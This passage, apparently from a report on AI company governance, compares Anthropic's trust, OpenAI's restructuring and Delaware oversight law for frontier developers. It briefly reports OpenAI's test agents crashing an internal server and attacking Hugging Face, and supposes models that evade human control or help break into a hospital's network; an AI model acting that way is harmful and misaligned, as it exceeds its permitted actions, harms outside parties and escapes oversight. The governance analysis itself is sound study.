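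However, the trust's four directors have a majority of only one. If one of them sided with the three directors elected by the founders' votes, the motion would fail by four votes to three. The trust's directors must also use their own judgment about the company, the public and the stockholders, so the trustees cannot count on them to vote as the trustees want.

Just after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors, Anthropic's clients and investors wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought something similar could happen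 at the company.

Hadfield has the better of this disagreement, at least now that the trust elects a majority. Four directors could lawfully dismiss Dario Amodei tomorrow. What has changed since 2023 is how the company could respond. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back through a revolt, while Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal power to overrule the body that chose the directors. Trustees who thought about forcing out a popular founder would have to take that into account. (It might also work the other way. A founder dismissed for cause could lose a vote in Founder LLC, although one departure would not end the founders' control.)

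Of the five cases, the release of a dangerous model is the one Anthropic built the trust for, and it is also the least clear. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that the prospectus does not make immediately clear who has the final say over such a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. Under Delaware's default rules, the board can overrule the chief executive on any business decision, but in practice it can do so only if somebody brings the decision to it in time.

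Anthropic set up a board committee on safety and risk, which makes this more likely. At the time of the October filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trustees can act only indirectly, by asking for information, talking to the directors and, if that fails, electing different ones. That might work against a slow decline in safety standards over a year, but it would be much less useful if a rival had just launched a better model and Anthropic's managers wanted to respond within a week. It is also not obvious that a release would count as one of the major changes that require advance notice to the trust. In 2023 Anthropic expected the board to make the most important decisions and the trust to influence them through its choice of directors.

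### Criticisms of the trustees' independence and record

Some of the criticism concerns how the trustees were chosen. The company picked the first trustees, who then picked the next ones, so the founders' early preferences may persist long after the people they chose have left. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thought the founders' part in the selection could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Anthropic answered in 2023 that it had looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks, and that later trustees would not need its approval. It is hard to see who else would have chosen the first group. That does less to justify the continuing duty to consult the chief executive about new trustees, although the trustees are free to ignore the advice.

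The trust was also slow to use its powers. According to the AI Lab Watch post, it should have elected its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Two trustees, Matheny and Christiano, left around the same time, and months later the trust had not replaced them. The charter entitled the trust to a majority of the board from November 2024. Anthropic announced that the trust had this majority 17 months later, on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Narasimhan.

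Anthropic justified going slowly by arguing that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes. This explains why the charter gave the trust its seats in stages, but not why the trust left seats unfilled after it had the right to fill them. In Anthropic's favour, it had publicly promised a trust-elected majority within four years of 2023, and it met that deadline with more than a year to spare.

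The trust's appointees did not hold their majority for long at first. Kreps left the board on 22 May 2026, and Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the public record in mid-2026, counted three trust-appointed directors out of six. He had trouble working out who they were. The announcement of Liddell's appointment in February had not mentioned the trust, and Kingston came to suspect that Anthropic was counting its own president, Daniela Amodei, as one of the trust's directors. He may have been wrong, but the trust is much less reassuring as a check on the board if an interested expert cannot tell which directors it chose.

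Kingston also found only three trustees instead of the intended five: the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. His list omits Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January. If three trustees decide by majority, two people can choose most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

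None of the three is a specialist in keeping AI systems under human control, as Christiano was. Kingston thought the group covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI less well, while noting that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about that danger. Mowshowitz, after reading the prospectus, similarly described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees exert influence mainly by choosing directors, and people who do not know the technical field will find it harder to pick directors who can tell a real warning from an exaggerated one. But experienced public officials may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive.

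These complaints were hard to settle because Anthropic had not published the relevant documents. Outsiders had to get the charter from the state, and AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic either to publish the trust agreement or to let an independent person read it in confidence. Anthropic had described the main terms in 2023 but left out the voting thresholds, so readers could not judge how easily stockholders could undo the trust. The stock-market listing led to more disclosure than the critics' efforts had, because securities law required the company to explain its share classes and voting rights to investors.

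The most serious criticism of the structure at the listing concerns the founders' control. The Class F share stops public stockholders from winning any general vote, so the trust now mainly has to restrain the founders, who need only the employees' support to overrule it. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual requirements. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee for board nominations and governance. Its audit and compensation committees have only independent directors.

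Anthropic argues in its prospectus that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charitable causes. A founder with $24 billion in shares would keep about $5 billion. The pledge probably weakens the temptation to put profit first, but a higher share price would still make each founder richer and give their chosen charities more to spend. The trustees have no such stake. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. The company declined to comment when Reuters asked about the founders' voting arrangement in September 2026.

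## How OpenAI's nonprofit came to control a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity and brought in investors later, so the arguments over its structure have mostly been about how much power the charity should keep. Anthropic, by contrast, started as a company with investors and later added a body to guard its mission.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would try to help humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only they or a state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's donors, including its first co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The nonprofit's spending in 2018, $51 million, was still roughly in line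 with that.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

The most impressive AI systems needed enormous computing power, and OpenAI (2019) concluded that it would have to invest billions of dollars. It set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. The cap would therefore make no difference unless the company was extraordinarily successful, but OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed its investors and staff.

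The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements with a prominent warning that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also reserved the benefits of licensing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit and humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft invested on these terms, starting with $1 billion and reaching a total of more than $13 billion by 2024. According to The Conversation, this investment did not give Microsoft a seat on the nonprofit's board.

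Most of the staff moved to the subsidiary, and the nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, warned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was serving its charitable purpose, since its products might serve that purpose too. Still, the nonprofit was now little more than a board with legal power over the subsidiary.

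### Altman's dismissal and return

The nonprofit's board, which governed all of OpenAI's activities, used that power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive and from the board (OpenAI, 2023). The directors accused him of being "not consistently candid" with them (O'Brien, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Legally, nobody could overrule the directors, because the nonprofit had no stockholders to vote them out and Microsoft had no vote on the board. But Microsoft could offer OpenAI's people jobs, and it announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Employees threatened to resign en masse and follow them. Murati pressed for Altman's return while standing in for him, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts. On 19 November the board replaced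 her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who held the job for two days. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors could choose a chief executive but could not make the staff work for that person. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have had full control of the company, but the company could have done little without them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for groups like these, people or suppliers that a company cannot easily replace and that have a large stake in its future profits. The profit cap did little to weaken their interest in growth, because an investor whose stake had already grown tenfold could still gain another tenfold before reaching a cap of 100 times the original investment.

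Participants gave different accounts of why the board acted. One of the former directors later said the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and that the mission came first. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, and reported to a special committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, as reported by The Japan Times (2024), the dismissal came from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

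OpenAI said WilmerHale had found that the directors acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that they had moved fast, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed.

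These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors who oversee a dangerous technology depend on what the chief executive tells them, so a loss of trust could be a mission-related reason for removal even if no particular product caused it. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is also modest, because a board can dismiss a chief executive for reasons that fall well short of requiring it.

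The episode is good evidence that a board with legal control can still lose to a company's staff and its main supplier. It is weaker evidence about a dispute over safety, because the directors never asked employees to choose between Altman and a specific precaution. Perhaps more of the staff would have stayed if the board had documented and explained its case, although they would have had the same money at stake.

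### The plan to give up control

The dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had a new reason to worry about a board they could not influence, and they put their worries into contracts. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, later invested $30 billion but could take back $10 billion if the restructuring fell through, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. In a letter that Obsolete obtained, OpenAI's lawyers also told the attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part because of the company's unusual governance. (Obsolete notes that this sits awkwardly with an earlier report that investors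 had wanted more of one funding round than was available.)

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business. The nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would also have held shares in the corporation, but kept no more control over it than any other minority stockholder.

In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* lists three Nobel laureates among their supporters, including Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift. OpenAI replied that any change would serve the public and that a richer nonprofit could do more for its mission.

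On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. SoftBank's finance chief said that for the investor "nothing has really changed", and Obsolete took this as a sign that the concession was fairly hollow. The remark may only have meant that OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps, which was probably what SoftBank cared about most.

### What the October 2025 recapitalization changed

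The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not objecting. Jennings announced largely similar conditions the next day.

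The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of these shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

Whether the charity gained financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. To use invented numbers, suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out exactly $1 trillion, the old terms would have left the nonprofit with nothing above the caps, while a 26% share gives it $260 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms but gets $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new terms are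 better for it up to about $1.35 trillion and worse beyond that. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the real caps for outsiders to do this sum properly, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) complains. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring.)

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A tax filing valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion for rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents this as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to spend on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks as the company grows. Not For Private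 Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution. Both are right about the incentive, because foundation directors can't pocket the money but still have good reason to want the share price to rise if they want to cure diseases.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove any of them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares with a vote on directors.

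Not For Private Gain found that stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the stakes held in October 2025, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would have taken about nine-tenths of all the other shares, which was impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would then have chosen the replacement. Investors could still use the threat of removal to pressure a director they thought too cautious.

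The table, which draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows what the nonprofit lost and what it would have lost under the abandoned plan.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors, can remove them and can halt releases |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
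| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% plus all profits above the caps | Perhaps 9–19% | 26% plus the warrant |
| Special authority over AGI | Yes | None mentioned | None |

### Directors who may consider only the mission

OpenAI's charter differs most clearly from Anthropic's on safety. On "safety and security issues", it replaces the usual duty to balance interests with a requirement that directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. If a three-month delay would make a model safer but cost stockholders $2 billion, OpenAI's directors must ignore that loss, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh it.

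The clause's strength depends on what its two main terms mean. OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions it treats as matters of safety and security. Not For Private Gain described it as a shortcoming that the clause does not clearly cover lobbying, for example, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with the mission. The mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is broad. A director who wanted to release a risky model early could argue that patients need the medicines it might help discover, or that the mission needs the revenue.

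OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission in its tax filings. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation, called this a sign that profit now ranked above safety, and argued that it would be hard to hold either board to a commitment that neither mission mentions.

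The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI was already using almost the same words in 2019, when it created the capped-profit company. The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes long-term safety, and the safety clause applies regardless of the wording of the tax form. But if the mission had kept the word "safely", directors who must consider "only the mission" would have had less room to argue about what it required.

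### From the advisory group to the Safety and Security Committee

Before OpenAI releases a powerful model, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. Under the company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough, according to Stokel-Walker. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still demand more safeguards or halt the release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

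OpenAI has not published that contract, so it is unclear whether every important release has to wait for the committee's approval or whether the committee must step in to stop one. In the second case, a release might go ahead simply because a busy part-time committee had not reviewed it in time. As of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework did not settle the question. It dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the power to halt a release.

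The committee has become stronger since it began. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Taylor led it, Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. According to the memorandum, its present authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has also kept private. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee.

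There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a release and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter also said the committee had met no pushback. The testimony shows that the committee does more than sign off on whatever it receives, but we cannot tell whether it has ever won a hard argument without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and at what cost.

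A veto over releases would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyberattack tests on 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. It also found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although the memorandum requires the company to provide staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs.

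In November 2026 Bonta sued both the company and the foundation over the attack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one for breaking the state's unfair competition law. Neither claim depends on the memorandum Bonta had signed a year earlier.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

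Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives all the information its directors regularly get, but he has no vote. At the recapitalization, every other foundation director also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It does keep the foundation's directors informed about the company, but those on both boards are supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people serving on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

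Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, went further, saying that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is some evidence against Weissman's view. In a way, so is the attempt by the nonprofit's directors to impose their judgment in November 2023, although they lost their seats.

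The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. California's memorandum had called for a "current" foundation director to fill this role, which might have required an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board. Adding a new director instead clearly satisfied Delaware's version of the condition and left the existing overlap between the two boards unchanged.

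Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Having no vote there frees him from a company director's duties to stockholders. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he brought the committee the kind of technical knowledge that critics said Anthropic's trustees lacked. He is also willing to criticize OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

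The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, and some have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, notes that Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who is independent. If the foundation wanted to replace the company's entire board by a simple majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the nine to vote themselves off it.

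## The case that existing corporate law already reaches AI risk

Under ordinary corporate law, directors of frontier developers have legal duties concerning dangerous technology, whether or not the company has a mission guardian like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Some lawyers think these duties already fill much of the legal gap that Anthropic described in 2023.

Gadinis makes this case most broadly. Companies themselves make the decisions that matter most, such as how to train a model, how thoroughly to test it and who may use it. He concludes that corporate law already is AI law, "not by design, but by structural necessity". His leading example is Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which two founders fought over the future of AI by arguing about charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control.

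In Gadinis's account, three parts of corporate law set limits. A company's legal form determines who has authority over safety, the oversight duty requires directors to pay attention to serious risks, and securities law requires candour with investors. A company that has satisfied all three knows "where the fences stand", as he puts it, but still has to decide what to do within those limits.

The direction comes from what Gadinis calls corporate ordering, the rules that companies write for themselves. Microsoft, for example, internally reviews higher-risk uses of AI. The review process has received more than 900 submissions and can escalate a case to the chief executive. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act largely reproduces Microsoft's arrangements. But he also finds that xAI, Musk's AI company, has written far fewer rules for its models than Anthropic or OpenAI, and that no outside rule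 governs the difference. Corporate law may therefore govern every important decision about AI and still leave the content of many of them to the company, so his argument is compatible with much of what Anthropic said about the law.

Securities law has the same limit, because a company can be truthful with investors while telling them very little about the risks to everyone else. A court let investors pursue a claim that General Motors' driverless-car business had misled them by saying that humans were "out of the loop", when remote operators stepped in every four or five miles. But courts dismissed complaints about Tesla calling its technology "absurdly safe", because they considered the phrase too vague for investors to rely on. Meta's whole statement of AI risk for 2025 was one sentence warning that its AI projects might not succeed.

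### How the oversight duty developed

The oversight duty deals with danger more directly. Directors breach it if they never try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings such a system produces. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out the duty in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006.

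*Stone* made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. As the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson points out, this means that charter clauses that protect directors from paying for carelessness do not cover a breach. But it also means that a breach requires bad faith. Directors must have known they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough.

For years these claims almost always failed early. In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court was not persuaded by the argument that Blue Bell had nominally complied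 with food regulations, because this did not show that the board itself monitored safety. Safe food is "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream, so the directors had to make a real effort to oversee it.

The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it, and did not act on the warning from the first crash.

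In January 2023 the same court extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. It allowed a claim against David Fairhurst, an executive at McDonald's, for consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). The opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023), also addresses officers' role in getting timely information to the board. This matters for AI because a company's head of safety or chief technology officer will usually see a warning before any director does. Five weeks after that ruling, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023).

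### Two boards at a frontier developer

Suppose a frontier developer's board reviews sales and product launches every quarter but has no regular way to learn whether new models can carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. The safety staff run good tests and send the results to the chief executive, who passes on whatever seems important. This board looks a lot like Blue Bell's. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that companies are adopting AI so quickly that even otherwise well-governed ones may lack the minimum reporting systems.

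No court has yet ruled on such a case. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies the duty to companies whose AI systems improve themselves and considers safety and control a plausible "mission-critical" risk for them. It also notes that *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger in a regulated industry, and that Delaware's judges have not automatically extended its reasoning to software.

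The board could fix the problem cheaply by creating a committee, scheduling reports and keeping minutes. Directors would have to check in good faith that the reporting works, but they would not have to understand how a model works internally. Checking can mean being suspicious of good news. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera points out that when AI does the monitoring, a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise, because the system may have stopped detecting problems. Outsiders would benefit somewhat, because the facts would at least reach people who can stop a release.

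Now suppose the reports do arrive. The head of safety writes to the directors that a model due for release next week helped testers break into a hospital's network, and that the safeguards against this failed half the time. The directors never discuss the letter, the company releases the model, and criminals use it in the same way. A stockholder would have a much better case here, particularly if the letter also warned that the release would break a safety law. But if the directors had discussed the letter, paid for two more weeks of testing and then released the model anyway, the case would probably fail, because courts presume that directors who respond to a warning do so in good faith, even if they respond poorly.

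Warnings may never reach the directors. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity by its agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing public shows that the directors heard about it. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never received, so a stockholder would have to argue that the reporting system was a sham or that an officer knowingly failed to pass the information on. The first argument would be difficult because OpenAI had a safety committee.

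### What a stockholder would have to plead

The right to sue directors for poor oversight belongs to the company. A stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless, usually because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. On a board of seven, that means making specific allegations against four directors. The complaint must explain what they knew and when, why the warning pointed to lawbreaking or a disaster of the kind that followed, and why their response amounted to bad faith. Stockholders must do this before they can demand evidence through discovery, though they can inspect some company records first.

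*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) shows how hard this is. The August 2026 decision dismissed a second case against Boeing's directors. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. The stockholders obtained the board's papers and used them to fill 95 pages with alleged red flags. The papers described an inexperienced workforce, defective parts from a supplier and employees who wrongly certified that they had completed steps in building an aircraft. In 2023, managers told the board that efforts to stop the false certifications had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement.

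Zurn held that this was an ongoing risk that managers were working on, not a warning that required the board to step in. Many of the other reports concerned problems unrelated to the missing bolts. Boeing's directors were also much better protected than in 2021, because the company had settled the earlier case partly by creating a safety committee and a system of regular reports. The oversight duty had therefore changed how the board worked, but it had not stopped an aircraft from leaving the factory without its bolts, and the new reports helped the directors win.

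Any damages go to the company. The settlement of the first Boeing case included $237.5 million, paid to Boeing itself. To resolve a criminal charge, Boeing had separately agreed with the Department of Justice to pay more than $2 billion in compensation to others.

This also limits how much harm an oversight claim can cover. If a developer's agents did $5 billion of damage to outsiders, and courts and regulators made the company pay $300 million, stockholders could try to recover that $300 million from the directors, along with the value of any business the company lost. The damages would not include the other $4.7 billion, because the company didn't lose it. The duty therefore makes directors answer for harm to the public only to the extent that the company has lost money because of it, usually through law outside corporate law.

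### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Delaware's courts also treat a company's legal obligations differently from its business risks. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may not let the company knowingly break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful risks, even large ones.

The SolarWinds case may be the closest precedent for an AI disaster. In 2020 attackers got into the software company's update system and used it to reach thousands of customers, including several federal agencies. Stockholders accused the board of failing to oversee cybersecurity, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022. The judge wrote that where no statute or regulation applies, how much effort to put into preventing crimes by third parties is an ordinary business decision. A board that released a model useful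 to hackers could make much the same defense.

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that non-binding standards might get around this problem where a company depends heavily on a technology and the risk is widespread. The SolarWinds case it cites is weak support. The judge could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable over a business risk, but knew of no Delaware case that had imposed liability for failing to monitor one. Non-binding standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, are more useful as evidence of what a serious reporting system looks like.

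Gadinis relies on the general law of liability instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Gadinis argues that a board cannot dismiss such a verdict as ordinary business risk, so user safety becomes mission critical and directors must monitor it. He sees the same pattern in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the design of GPT-4o. OpenAI allegedly overruled its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor.

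This argument is plausible, especially if many similar verdicts follow, but it goes beyond what Delaware's courts have held. Whether a design is unreasonably dangerous is often unclear until a jury decides, so it is hard to show that directors knew they were breaking the law. The argument is also strongest when a company's own users are harmed. Someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may find it much harder to win the first verdict.

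New safety statutes are a stronger answer because each turns some business risks into legal ones. Gadinis describes a decision at OpenAI that shows how much this could matter. In June 2025 the company's system flagged a user's account for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged OpenAI to notify the authorities. Its leaders instead closed the account because the case did not meet the company's own threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The user later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. While the company sets the only threshold, directors can treat such a decision as a matter of judgment. If Canada makes reporting compulsory, as it is considering, directors would have to try in good faith to make sure the company reports.

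The duty can make a statute matter even when its penalties are small. If a safety law had a maximum fine of $1 million and a release that violated it would earn $500 million, a board that cared only about money would approve the release and pay the fine. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly do this are disloyal to the company, even if it comes out $499 million ahead. Stockholders who shared in that gain would have little reason to sue, so the rule probably works mostly through the advice lawyers give boards.

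California's SB 53 already gives directors a specific legal obligation to oversee, because it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School explains that a board whose lawyers never told it about the law has governed badly, while a board that knew about the law and ignored it is open to a claim of bad faith. Directors have to take the plan's promises seriously, but the developer writes the plan, and if it promises little, directors have little to enforce. The law doesn't require a plan from developers whose models fall below its computing threshold.

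### Small adjustments or a new corporate law

Matera thinks courts can rely on the existing duty and don't need new kinds of fiduciary duty. He argues that AI changes how directors prove their good faith, but not the legal standard. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) takes the opposite view, that rules designed for a human-driven world "cannot keep up". Chen Wang and Ke Xu, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do We Need a Digital Corporate Law?*, also doubt that gradual change will be enough. They consider a new duty to take reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising AI systems, and suggest that directors might breach their duty of care by failing to use AI for an important decision. They would also like some corporate law rules written in a form that computers can read and apply.

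Much of this disagreement concerns companies that use AI to run themselves, such as a bank whose software filters the complaints its directors see. That problem is real, but Anthropic's is different. A board could carefully check every AI system it relied on and still approve a release that was good for stockholders and terrible for everyone else.

Fan and Nguyen propose a more modest reform aimed at developers, which would amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. This would prevent a repeat of Blue Bell, where food safety was not on the board's agenda, though Boeing had such a committee when a panel blew off one of its jets. Tallarita, whose work Jotwell reviews, concludes that corporate governance offers only limited solutions to the risks inherent in AI.

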